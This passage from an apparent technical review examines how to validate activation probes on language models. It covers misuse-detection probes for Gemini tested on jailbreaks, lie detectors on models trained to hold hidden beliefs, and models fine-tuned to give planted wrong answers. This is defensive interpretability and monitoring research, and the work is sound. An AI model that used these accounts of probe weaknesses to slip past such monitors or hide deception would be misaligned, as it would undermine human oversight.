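| FGSM | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| PGD | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

HDMI had the highest reliability on both models. The ranking of the older methods again depended on the model, with AlterRep beating the gradient methods on Llama 3 but losing to them on Pythia-70M. Part of HDMI's advantage may come from the weak probes that the other methods rely on. On some Pythia-70M tasks, these probes were only about 70% accurate, which made the methods unstable until the researchers moved more data into training.

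The study also uses CausalGym, a benchmark of paired sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, such as "John walked because" and "Jane walked because". The researchers chose the type of the most recent preposition among the last 12 tokens as the property that should stay the same. In one set of sentences, which tests reflexive pronouns after a relative clause, all four methods had a selectivity of exactly 1.0000 on both models. One possible explanation is that those sentences rarely contain a preposition. The validation probe would then give nearly the same output every time, so the perfect scores would be weak evidence that the methods leave the property unchanged.

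The researchers report accuracies above 90% for their probes on most tasks. This is again accuracy at predicting labels from unedited vectors, and their objection to probes inside interventions applies equally to the validation probes used to score those interventions. The objection matters more for HDMI than for the older methods. AlterRep was trained on the subject's number and not on the verb, so when it changes BERT's verb, the change is partly independent evidence of success. HDMI directly raises the score of one verb over another, so large enough steps guarantee a changed verb. Only the validation probe can show whether HDMI changed the subject's number or just the model's preference between two words.

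## How should the layer, pooling, regularisation and random seed be chosen?

Canby and colleagues searched over the depth, width and learning rate of their probes. A researcher also has to decide how to split the labelled data, which layer and token to read, how to combine vectors from several tokens, how strongly to penalise large weights, when to stop training, how many examples to label, and which random seed to use. All of these choices can affect validation accuracy, and most also change what the probe measures.

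### Splitting the labelled data

If a researcher splits sentences at random, "the boy with the keys" may land in the training set and "the boy with the coins" in the validation set. A probe can then classify the second sentence correctly from the word "boy" alone. If the researcher keeps all sentences with the same subject noun in one set, the probe has to use something that "boy" shares with nouns it was not trained on. The probe may score lower on this split, because the score measures how well it generalises to new nouns.

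Related examples can also share a document, an author or a template. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers made long test prompts by inserting short harmful requests into large amounts of code. They removed 1,711 of the 2,147 prompts because the requests in them matched the training data, and a probe might have recognised those requests without being good at long prompts. This left 436 prompts.

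Grouping also affects how precise the score is, because errors on related examples tend to occur together. If n examples come in groups of m, and errors within a group have a correlation of r, then

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) r)

If 500 validation sentences come in groups of ten, with a within-group correlation of 0.2, the effective sample size is 179. The standard error of a 90% accuracy is then 2.2 percentage points, compared with 1.3 if the sentences were independent.

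### Choosing the layer and the token

A search over layers finds where the labels are easiest to predict. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. Ordinary probes did best on average at layer 20 of the language model Gemma-2-9B. In Llama-3.1-8B, they did best at layer 16, about halfway through, but only by a slim margin. Kramár and colleagues also used a layer halfway through Gemini.

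Choosing the layer with the highest accuracy is a sensible way to build a predictor, but it can mislead a researcher who wants to know what the model encodes. Suppose BERT reads "the boy with the keys" and encodes the subject as singular in an early layer, then as plural in a later one because of "keys". Faithful probes on the two layers would give different answers, and only the early one would match the label, "singular". Choosing by accuracy would therefore favour layers in which the model has not yet made its mistake. If a claim concerns a particular layer, such as the one an intervention edits, the researcher should probe that layer. Otherwise, reporting the scores for all layers is more informative than reporting only the best one. The researcher should tune the other settings separately for each layer, because a regularisation penalty that suits one layer may be too strong for another.

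The choice of token matters for similar reasons. A probe on the vector for "boy" can read the grammatical number from the word itself, but a probe at the masked position can find it only if the model has moved that information there from elsewhere in the sentence. In models that read from left to right, a token's vector contains nothing about later tokens, so Kantamneni and colleagues probe the last token, which comes after all the relevant text.

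The last token can also be misleading. One of their tasks was distinguishing text written by people from text written by ChatGPT. The ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. A single feature that responded mainly to punctuation reached an AUROC of 0.82, so given one text of each kind, it ranked them correctly 82% of the time. Researchers can avoid this by reading a token that is identical in every example. BERT's mask token already is, and for other models they can add the same closing words to every text.

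### Pooling over tokens

When a property may show up anywhere in a text, researchers often pool information from all of its tokens. Let xⱼ be the vector for token j of n, and let sⱼ = v · xⱼ be the score that a linear probe gives it. Common ways of combining the scores are:

mean = (1/n) Σⱼ sⱼ

maximum = maxⱼ sⱼ

attention = Σⱼ aⱼ sⱼ, where aⱼ = exp(q · xⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q · xₖ)

rolling mean = the highest average of sⱼ over any L tokens in a row

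The probe learns the vector q, which determines how much weight each token gets. In the Gemini study, the attention probes first passed each token's vector through a small MLP, then added the results of several attention calculations, called heads. Kramár and colleagues also combined attention with rolling means by taking an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeping the highest average.

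The methods differ most on long texts. Suppose a harmful request takes up 20 consecutive tokens that each score 5, while every other token scores −0.1. Suppose the attention probe gives each token in the request 55 times as much weight as each token outside it.

| Length of prompt (tokens) | Mean | Attention | Maximum | Rolling mean of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 | 4.65 | 5 | 5 |
| 10,000 | −0.09 | 0.41 | 5 | 5 |
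| 1,000,000 | −0.10 | −0.09 | 5 | 5 |

The rest of the prompt dilutes the mean quickly and the attention score more slowly. The maximum does not change, but it produces more false alarms on longer prompts. If one harmless token in 100,000 gets a high score by accident, and these accidents are independent, the maximum gives a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless prompts with 100 tokens and on almost all of those with a million. A rolling mean is less sensitive to such accidents. One stray token with a score of 5 gives a rolling mean of only 0.41, so a threshold of 1 would exclude it and still detect the request.

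The Gemini results follow the same pattern. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Only the last probe below was trained with long prompts.

| Probe | Long attacks missed (%) | Harmless long prompts flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.1 | 0.5 |
| Attention | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| Maximum | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| Maximum, 20 heads | 0.0 | 82.1 |
| Attention with rolling means | 3.0 | 1.2 |
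| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.3 | 1.2 |

Training on long prompts solved the problem too, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

Pooling can also make one representation look better than another. Kantamneni and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. When all probes used only the last token, probes on these features beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of tasks. The share rose to 19.6% when only the feature probes used maximum pooling, then fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could use attention pooling, so much of the apparent advantage came from pooling.

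For a researcher studying encoded values, pooling changes the claim that a good score supports. A probe that pools with attention could learn to find the subject of a sentence and then read its grammatical number from the vector for "boy". Its success would show that the vectors together contain enough information to do this, but the probe would have identified the subject itself, and the model may never bring the information together in one place.

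### Standardisation and regularisation

Activations can vary on very different scales. To standardise them, a researcher subtracts each activation's mean and divides by its standard deviation, calculating both from the training set alone so that no information leaks from the validation or test sets. Without a penalty on the weights, standardising does not change what a linear probe can compute, because different weights can undo the rescaling.

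If the probe is trained with a penalty on its weights, the scale of the activations affects which ones it uses. The most common penalty adds λ Σ w² to the loss, where λ sets its strength. Suppose one activation has a standard deviation of 100 and another has 1. To have the same influence on the score, the smaller one needs a weight 100 times as large, which adds 10,000 times as much to the penalty. The penalty therefore favours the larger activation when both predict the label equally well. Standardising the activations removes this bias, but it also magnifies those that barely vary and may be mostly noise. Either choice affects which part of the vector the probe uses, and the model's later layers may use a different part.

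The type of penalty also affects how the probe divides weight between redundant activations. Suppose activations a₁ and a₂ always have the same value, +1 for singular and −1 for plural, and the probe needs weights that add up to 1. If the penalty is the sum of squared weights, it is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 for an even split and 1 for using a₁ alone, so the probe will use both equally. If the penalty is the sum of absolute values, it is 1 for both solutions, so it doesn't determine which one the probe learns.

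All these solutions have the same validation accuracy, but they can give different results after an intervention. If the model uses only a₁ and an edit flips it from +1 to −1, the encoded value has changed completely. A probe that splits its weight evenly computes 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 1 = 0 and gives both answers a probability of 0.5. As a validation probe, it would measure a completeness of 0.5 for a perfect edit.

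Kantamneni and colleagues tried ten penalty strengths for logistic regression, covering ten orders of magnitude, and kept the one with the highest validation AUROC. This is a reasonable default for prediction. With up to 1,024 training examples per task, logistic regression was most often the best of the methods they tested, which also included small MLPs, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees, and regression on a reduced set of up to 100 directions. Hewitt and Liang's experiments show why a researcher might want a stronger penalty than the one with the best validation score, but they don't provide a rule for setting it in advance. If several strengths score about the same, the researcher can check whether the resulting probes make the same predictions on individual inputs, since the average score does not show this.

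### When to stop training

With early stopping, the researcher measures validation loss during training and keeps the weights from the checkpoint with the lowest loss. This limits how far the weights can grow, much as a penalty does. It also makes every checkpoint a candidate, so a search over 36 settings with 100 checkpoints each has 3,600 candidates, although many are almost identical.

Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, avoided early stopping for this reason. They were comparing validation with other ways of selecting networks that predict properties of molecules and proteins, and early stopping would have let validation influence the result a second time. Instead, they trained every network for 100 passes through the data. The drawback of a fixed length is that some candidates may not have finished learning. In their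 study, the training error of more than half of the networks fell by over 10% in the second half of training.

Kramár and colleagues trained their Gemini probes for 1,000 steps and saw little or no overfitting on the validation sets. When there is so little overfitting, training for a fixed number of steps is simpler and leaves the validation data for other choices.

### How many labelled examples are enough?

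The size of probing datasets varies from hundreds of examples to more than 100,000. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, proposed a way to estimate how many a study needs when its aim is to compare two probes or two representations:

1. Run a small pilot study and record the difference between the two scores.
2. Halve this difference. If neither score is off by more than this amount, their order is correct.
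3. Use a generalisation bound, which limits how far a trained probe's score can be from the best in its family, to find the number of training examples that achieves this margin.
4. Add examples for validation and testing.

The bound they use for accuracy is

margin = √(2 ln(2|F| / δ) / n)

where n is the number of training examples, |F| is the number of different probes in the family and δ is the probability that the bound fails. For logistic regression on vectors of 4,096 numbers, with δ set to one in 100 million, they calculate that a margin of 0.05 takes about 40,000 training examples. This would suit a pilot with a ten-point difference. If validation and testing each get an eighth as many examples as training, the total is 50,000.

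Zhu and colleagues miscount the possible probes in this calculation. The probe has 4,097 parameters, each stored in 32 bits, so each can take 2³² values. They multiply these numbers to get 2³² × 4,097 possible probes, but the parameters vary independently, so the correct number is (2³²)⁴⁰⁹⁷. With this correction, a margin of 0.05 requires about 73 million examples. With 65,536 examples, the margin rises from the 0.039 they give to 1.67, which is useless because accuracy cannot exceed 1.

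The recommended sizes may still be useful as a rule of thumb. Zhu and colleagues report that in their case studies these sizes always gave a statistical power above 0.8, meaning a test would detect the difference between the two probes more than 80% of the time. Only those experiments support the recommendation, because the corrected bound guarantees nothing at these sizes.

They measured power with McNemar's test, which looks only at the examples that one probe gets right and the other gets wrong:

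χ² = (n₁ − n₂)² / (n₁ + n₂)

n₁ is the number of examples that only probe 1 gets right, and n₂ is the number that only probe 2 gets right. Suppose probe 1 is two points more accurate on 1,000 test sentences. If n₁ is 40 and n₂ is 20, χ² is 6.7, above the usual threshold of 3.84. If n₁ is 110 and n₂ is 90, χ² is only 2, and the same two-point difference could easily be due to chance. Zhu and colleagues warn that if a pilot finds a difference of only about half a point, there may be no real difference to detect, even with a larger dataset. They also show that the margin for control-task selectivity is twice as wide, because selectivity is a difference between two scores. The same precision therefore takes four times as much data.

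### How to validate with few examples

The number of labels also determines how a researcher can choose between settings. Kantamneni and colleagues changed their method with the number of examples available for training and validation:

| Examples | How they chose the settings |
|---|---|
| Up to 3 | Highest AUROC on the training examples |
| 4 to 12 | Train on all but two examples, test on those two, and repeat for every pair |
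| 13 to 128 | Divide into six parts, train on five and test on the sixth, and repeat for each part |
| More than 128 | Train on 80% and validate on 20% |

With 12 examples there are 66 pairs to leave out, so each setting needs 66 training runs. This is feasible because the datasets are small. Leaving out one example at a time would not work for AUROC, which needs at least one positive and one negative example.

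The change at 128 examples is harder to justify on statistical grounds. With 128 examples, each one is used for validation once, but with 129 only about 26 are, so the standard error of a 90% accuracy rises from roughly 2.7 percentage points to 5.9. A researcher with a few hundred examples and a probe that trains quickly would do better to keep using several folds.

With very few examples, none of these methods can distinguish the candidates well. Kantamneni and colleagues found that most of their methods had a perfect validation score in the smallest datasets. The choice then depended on a tie-breaking rule, which favoured sparse autoencoder probes. Any such rule should therefore be reported with the method.

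### The random seed

The seed determines a probe's starting weights and often the order of its training examples. If a linear probe with a squared penalty is trained to completion, the seed should make no difference, because there is only one best solution. MLP and attention probes can end up with different weights from different seeds.

Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe with 100 seeds and kept the seed with the lowest validation loss. Compared with using the seed with the median validation loss, this lowered the test loss by 0.008 on average, but the median improvement was only 0.003. For one type of probe, it made the test loss slightly worse. The difference between the best type and a linear probe was about 0.04, so they recommend spending more effort on architecture than on seeds.

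They found a similar pattern on 12 public datasets with Gemma-2-9B. The best seed raised AUROC by 0.011 over the median seed, while the best architecture beat the linear probe by 0.109. They picked the best seed using the test data, so a researcher choosing on validation data could expect to gain less than 0.011. The gap between architectures is also too large, because they trained the linear probe with settings meant for probes with at least ten times as many parameters. The linear probe's median AUROC was 0.814, compared with 0.944 for the logistic regression probes from Kantamneni and colleagues, which are also linear. The best architectures beat those logistic regression probes by only about 0.03.

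When the target is an encoded value, retraining with different seeds can also show where the labels and training method do not determine the answer. This is the case for any sentence on which two equally accurate probes disagree. It is better to report the disagreement than to hide it by choosing the seed with the higher score. Agreement between seeds is weaker evidence, since the probes may all have learned the same misleading cue.

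### Why the winning score is too high

Every additional setting gives the researcher more candidates to choose from, and the best of many scores is partly luck. Suppose 36 probes all have a true accuracy of 90%, and the researcher measures each on 500 validation examples. The standard error is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 500) = 0.013

or 1.3 percentage points. If the probes' errors were independent, the highest of the 36 scores would on average be about 2.1 standard errors too high, so the winner would appear to have an accuracy of nearly 93%. If the researcher also searched over 12 layers, there would be 432 candidates and the winner would appear to reach 94%.

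In practice the probes share the same validation examples and tend to fail on the same ones. If the correlation between their scores is r, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − r). At r = 0.75 it halves, and the best of the 36 probes would appear to reach about 91.4%. More validation data also reduces the excess, to at most 0.3 points with 50,000 examples, so this is mainly a problem for small datasets.

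Kramár and colleagues saw this effect in an automated search. They generated about 2,500 probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the best-scoring versions. Validation error dropped sharply early on, but they think much of this drop came from lucky seeds, and test error improved less than validation error. They reduced the problem by scoring each design with several seeds.

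Adding candidates can make the selected probe worse. Kantamneni and colleagues added sparse autoencoder probes to their five ordinary methods. Using validation data, they selected the new probes on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly.

The simplest remedy is a test set that plays no part in any choice. If a researcher sees the test score, changes a setting and tests again, the test set has become a second validation set. With too few labels to set aside a large test set, nested validation is an alternative:

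1. Divide the labelled examples into five parts, keeping related examples together.
2. Set one part aside. Use the other four to carry out the whole selection, including its own cross-validation, then train the selected probe on all four.
3. Measure this probe on the part set aside.
4. Repeat for each part and average the five scores.

With 36 candidates and five folds inside each selection, this takes 905 training runs. The average estimates how well the selection procedure works, because each round may select a different probe. To get a single probe for later use, the researcher runs the selection once more on all the data.

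Nested validation and a separate test set both correct the estimate of how well a probe predicts labels. But if the model encodes something other than the labelled property, and the probe infers the label from that, the probe will still score well on both.

### When the validation data differ from the data of interest

A test set can reveal problems only on the kinds of data it contains. Kramár and colleagues deliberately drew their validation and test sets from different distributions. The validation sets contained short attacks and short ordinary prompts unrelated to coding. The test sets added long prompts, multi-turn conversations, and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). Their short ordinary prompts were all about coding.

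They used the validation sets to choose the seed and the alarm threshold. For the threshold, they weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. But they could not have learned from short prompts that averaging fails on long ones. They chose the architecture based on test-set results, so the winner's test error of 2.64% is probably a little low. The linear probe's error was 6.18%, and choosing on the test sets can't explain a gap that large. The best three designs, however, were statistically indistinguishable.

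The researchers wanted probes that detected misuse, and they could measure this because experts had labelled the attacks. The study therefore shows how to select a predictor under realistic conditions, but not how to find out whether Gemini itself represents a request as harmful.

Validation also becomes less reliable when the labels are wrong. If a share e of yes-or-no labels is flipped at random, a probe with a true accuracy of A has an expected score of e + A(1 − 2e). With a quarter of the labels flipped, a real difference of four points shrinks to two, so chance has more influence on the choice. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore did not use validation to choose between methods in their experiments with flipped labels. They also did not use it when the test prompts came from a different distribution, for example after translation into another language. In both cases they compared logistic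 regression with one sparse autoencoder probe instead. Systematic errors are worse than random ones, because a probe that learns them gets a higher validation score.

A large drop in accuracy on new data does not by itself show that validation selected the wrong model. Nagarsekar and colleagues trained 48 networks at a time and compared their rankings on validation data and new data. For molecules, the rank correlation was between 0.44 and 0.77, even when the new molecules had unfamiliar structures. For two protein tasks it was 0.01 and −0.10, so the validation ranking was almost useless for predicting which network would do best. They also tried to make validation fail on a drug-response task by moving the most difficult examples into the test set, but the correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.83 and 0.71 in two trials because the same examples were difficult for all the networks.

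In one of the protein tasks, the networks trained on proteins that worked poorly and had to predict how well better ones would work. Choosing the network with the fewest parameters gave a lower error than choosing by validation in 18 of 30 repetitions and a higher error in only two. Nagarsekar and colleagues traced this advantage to the other settings. The smallest network's learning rate, dropout and weight decay were effectively random, and they happened to be closer to the best values than those that validation selected. The result is therefore not good evidence for preferring simple models, and the best available network was typically four times as wide as the one either method chose.

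This was the only one of eight conditions in which choosing the smallest network did significantly better than choosing by validation. It did worse in all five molecule conditions, clearly so in three. The same confusion could arise with probes, for example under a rule that takes the simplest candidate within a tolerance. If the small probes in a search also have different learning rates or penalties from the large ones, they may succeed because of those settings rather than their size. A researcher can check this by varying only the size, then repeating the comparison with each size tuned separately.

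## What can check a probe besides held-out labels?

Held-out labels cannot show how a probe behaves when the model encodes something other than the label. Researchers have therefore also checked probes using models with planted answers, the rules of logic, edits that change a model's output, and agreement between probes. Most of this work concerns whether the model represents a statement as true, because researchers hope to detect output that contradicts what the model represents.

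### Models with a planted answer

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contains "Bob". In the addition task, the model judges whether a sum is correct. When the prompt contains "Bob", it accepts a sum only if the first digit of the result is one too high, so it accepts 13 + 24 = 47 and rejects 13 + 24 = 37. Mallen and colleagues created 12 such tasks and, for each one, fine-tuned eight models ranging from 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

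They then trained probes on Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. In Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the model's output, so a probe trained on them could learn to predict either one. In Bob's prompts the two differ, so the probe's predictions show which one it learned. An ordinary test set, drawn only from Alice's prompts, could not show this.

The study compared seven linear methods. Three of them, logistic regression, difference-of-means and linear discriminant analysis (LDA), use activations from the last token of the prompt. Logistic regression is the usual linear probe. A difference-of-means probe uses the direction from the average vector for false statements to the average for true ones, and LDA corrects this direction for the way activations vary together. The other four use contrast pairs, each made of two copies of a prompt that end in opposite answers. Two of these,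 contrast-consistent search (CCS) and a method based on principal components (CRC), find their direction without labels.

Mallen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful behaviour it recovered:

share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. In the harder of the two tests below, probes were trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The floor was 0.53 and the ceiling was 0.87, so a share of 0.75 of the gap means an AUROC of about 0.79.

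| Method | Alice to Bob, all questions | Alice's easy to Bob's hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, contrast pairs | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Difference of means, contrast pairs | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Logistic regression | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Difference of means | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| LDA | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| CCS | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| CRC | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Every method recovered more than half of the gap, so the probes mostly tracked the correct answer even when the model gave another. The methods that used labels did better than the two that did not. Contrast pairs helped, but their activations come from a token position that the fine-tuning did not cover, and Mallen and colleagues advise caution about those results.

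The choice of layer also mattered, because probes in later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead of the truth. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer whose AUROC on Alice's prompts exceeded 0.5 by at least 95% of the best layer's margin. If the best layer scored 0.90, they would accept the first layer to reach 0.88. This rule gives up a little validation performance to avoid layers where the output dominates. They based it partly on results from these same models, so it needs testing on others.

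### Does the ranking carry over to ordinary models?

Even in a quirky model, the experimenters only partly know the encoded value. They trained the model to give Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, but they didn't train it to keep representing the correct answer there. Scoring probes against the correct answers assumes that the model still represents them. This assumption is plausible for arithmetic, because a linear probe could hardly check a sum by itself. It is weaker for the sentiment of a review, which a linear probe can roughly predict from the words alone.

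The ranking also changed within the study. With Mistral 7B, varying the wording of the prompts lowered CCS's recovered share from 0.67 to −0.01 and raised logistic regression's from 0.63 to 0.70. When Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights instead of their usual small set of added weights, the difference-of-means probe fell from 0.68 to 0.57, just below CCS at 0.58. If the ranking depends on how the experimenters planted the errors, we should not expect it to hold for errors that arise on their own.

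Ordinary errors rarely come with a keyword either. Mallen and colleagues point out that a model might always rely on a mechanism that does not track truth, but that might give wrong answers only on questions people cannot check. There would then be no truthful "Alice" prompts to learn from. They also doubt that an ordinary model represents every persona's beliefs in every context, since its vectors have limited capacity.

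*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tests whether lie detectors that work on one kind of lying also work on another. Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, four detectors, two of them activation probes, all did better on more capable models when prompts led the model to lie. Cooney then tried them on 13 models trained to hold a hidden belief and state the opposite. Both probes did much worse, as did a detector based on output probabilities. A researcher who had validated a probe on prompted lies would therefore have greatly overestimated how well it detects trained ones.

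Planted values are still useful for ruling out probes. A probe that follows Bob's answers in a quirky model is a poor candidate for finding truth elsewhere. The planted value need not be a yes-or-no answer. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe a secret word that appeared in neither its training data nor its prompt. Methods that read the model's internals recovered the word, but so did methods that used only its answers. Success on this model therefore does not show that a method can find information that questioning the model would miss.

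### Logical consistency as a substitute for labels

In the earlier example of 1,000 sentences, selection by accuracy penalised the faithful probe for the 50 sentences on which the model disagreed with the labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, avoided this penalty by training a probe without labels. Their method, CCS, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. It works as follows:

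1. Write each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and record the model's activations for both.
2. Subtract the average "Yes" vector from every "Yes" vector, and the average "No" vector from every "No" vector, so that the probe cannot simply detect which word came last.
3. Train a linear probe that turns each vector into a probability of being true, p₊ for "Yes" and p₋ for "No", by minimising the loss below.
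4. Answer each question with the average of p₊ and 1 − p₋.

The loss for one question is

L = [p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve this by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalises a probe that gives neither answer a low probability. With p₊ = 0.9 and p₋ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. With both at 0.5, the loss is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

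The loss does not determine which end of the probe's direction means "true". Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy, which required a small amount of label information.

Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, adjusted to remove a bias towards one option, and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. A more relevant test used a misleading prefix, a list of questions with wrong answers. The prefix lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that CCS found something other than the model's next output, but the evidence comes from only one model because most of them were robust to the prefix.

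### What else satisfies the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss cannot distinguish truth from any other yes-or-no feature of the questions. Let h be such a feature, with the value 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest. Define a probe by

p₊ = h and p₋ = 1 − h

When h = 1, the loss is [1 − (1 − 0)]² + min(1, 0)² = 0. When h = 0, it is [0 − (1 − 1)]² + min(0, 1)² = 0. The loss can never be negative, so this probe is optimal for any binary feature h, such as whether the question contains an even number of letters.

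A second theorem covers probes whose outputs are not exactly 0 or 1. You can change any trained probe's answers on whichever questions you choose by replacing p₊ with 1 − p₊ and p₋ with 1 − p₋ for those questions. The consistency term stays the same because the old and new values of p₊ + p₋ are equally far from one. The confidence term can change, from 0.04 to 0.01 in the example above, so Farquhar and colleagues prove the theorem for a version of the loss that treats 0 and 1 symmetrically.

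These proofs show that such probes exist, but a linear probe may not be able to represent most of them, and training may not find the others. To address this, Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews and took activations from Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Three unsupervised methods (CCS, principal components and clustering) then predicted the sentiment of the reviews no better than chance. Principal components and clustering predicted the random word well, and a substantial number of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, predicted it perfectly.

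In another experiment, the prompt stated a character's opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive", and the probes learned to predict her opinion instead of the sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt, rather than tracking a representation of her opinion.

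In a third setting, the prompt included no opinion on the text being classified, but its earlier examples showed Alice giving wrong answers about companies and right answers about everything else. Nearly half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer on new texts about companies, while performing well on other topics. The other two unsupervised methods mostly gave the correct answer. A consistency check cannot catch this error, because a character's beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own.

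Labels rule out the random words, since "Banana" was equally common after positive and negative reviews. Logistic regression with labels also worked well in all these experiments. This is a reason to train with labels even when they are imperfect. But Farquhar and colleagues note that nobody has a well-defined procedure for labelling what a model knows, as opposed to what people know.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) traces the failure to the normalisation step. Subtracting the two averages removes the most prominent difference within a contrast pair, which is the final word. The probe then finds the next most prominent difference, which may not be truth. Prominence depends on the prompt's wording. On questions about common misconceptions, Farquhar and colleagues got clearly different accuracies from three reasonable prompts, and the default was not the best. Picking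 the prompt with the highest accuracy means selecting by labels again.

### Negated statements and new datasets

Logic also helps test a finished probe. If a probe tracks truth, inserting "not" into a statement should reverse the probe's output. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tested CCS and Azaria and Mitchell's supervised probe on LLaMA 30b. Both failed to generalise in very basic ways, and the supervised probe failed on statements containing "not".

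*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) reports that for statements like "The city of Paris is in France", truth and the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the text have a correlation of 0.85. For the negated versions, the correlation is −0.63, because "France" is a likely word after "The city of Paris is not in" even though it makes the statement false. A probe that has learned to detect likely text or closely associated words will therefore score well on the first set and fail on the second. Marks and Tegmark found that training on statements together with their negations improved generalisation.

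A probe can pass the negation test without tracking truth, because whether most people believe a statement usually reverses under negation too. Marks and Tegmark say that their simple, uncontroversial statements cannot separate truth from common belief. Levinstein and Herrmann argue on conceptual grounds that the two probing methods they examine would probably fail even if language models do have beliefs.

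A broader test is to train a probe on one subject and apply it to another. *How well do truth probes generalise?*, an online report, did this with 1,440 probes, one for each combination of eight methods, 18 datasets and ten layers of Llama-2-13b-chat. It scored each probe by dividing its accuracy on a new dataset by the accuracy of the best probe trained on that dataset. In the middle and late layers, 36% of probes scored more than 80%. The best was a difference-of-means probe on layer 21, trained to recognise the topics of texts, averaging 92.8%.

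The methods differed little overall, though those that used labels did somewhat better, as in the quirky models. LDA was the exception. It scored better than the difference of means on familiar data but worse on new data, so a researcher who chose between the two by ordinary validation would pick the one that generalises worse. LDA also came last among the supervised methods in the quirky models, so this part of the ranking carried over.

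The measure makes weak probes look better than they are. On a dataset with two answers, guessing recovers 50% of the best probe's accuracy if that probe is perfect, but 80% if it is only 62.5% accurate. The author says these reference accuracies looked sensible but reports only one of them, 99.3%. To check whether the probes only detected likely text, the author also tested them on TruthfulQA, a set of questions with tempting false answers. Of the probes that recovered more than 80%, 94.6% appeared to measure something beyond likelihood, although many did worse than prompting the model.

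All these tests still compare probes with labels, just on more varied data. They can reveal that a probe relies on the wording of one dataset, but a probe still loses points when it accurately reflects a model's mistake.

### Effects on the model's output

If a probe has found the direction the model uses for truth, moving the activations along it should change how the model treats a statement. Marks and Tegmark tested this by prompting LLaMA-2 models to label claims such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'" as true or false. They added each probe's direction to the activations at the end of false statements and scored the effect on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as true ones.

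| Training statements | 13B, logistic regression | 13B, difference of means | 70B, logistic regression | 70B, difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations of cities | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Locations of cities, with negations | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| "x is larger than y" | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| "Larger" and "smaller" | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

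The truth probes had very similar accuracy on the Spanish statements, so validation accuracy would not have revealed the large differences in their effects in the smaller model. The advantage of the difference-of-means probe was much smaller in the larger model. When the edits went from true to false instead, both types of truth probe had effects of at least 0.89, and logistic regression had the larger effect for both sets of city statements.

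The last row shows that a large effect on the output does not establish that a direction represents truth. The probe in that row learned to separate likely from unlikely text rather than true from false, and it classified truth poorly. Its difference-of-means direction still had an effect of about 0.7 in both models. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because truth and likelihood are so closely correlated (0.95) for these Spanish statements.

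A direction can also be good for editing and bad for reading, or the reverse. Suppose that a statement's truth, t, and an unrelated feature, f, determine two activations:

x = t + 0.5f
y = f

Let t and f each be +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common. The average vector is (1, 0) for true statements and (−1, 0) for false ones, so the difference-of-means probe uses only x. The max-margin probe, which logistic regression approaches after long training, computes x − 0.5y. Both probes classify all four combinations correctly.

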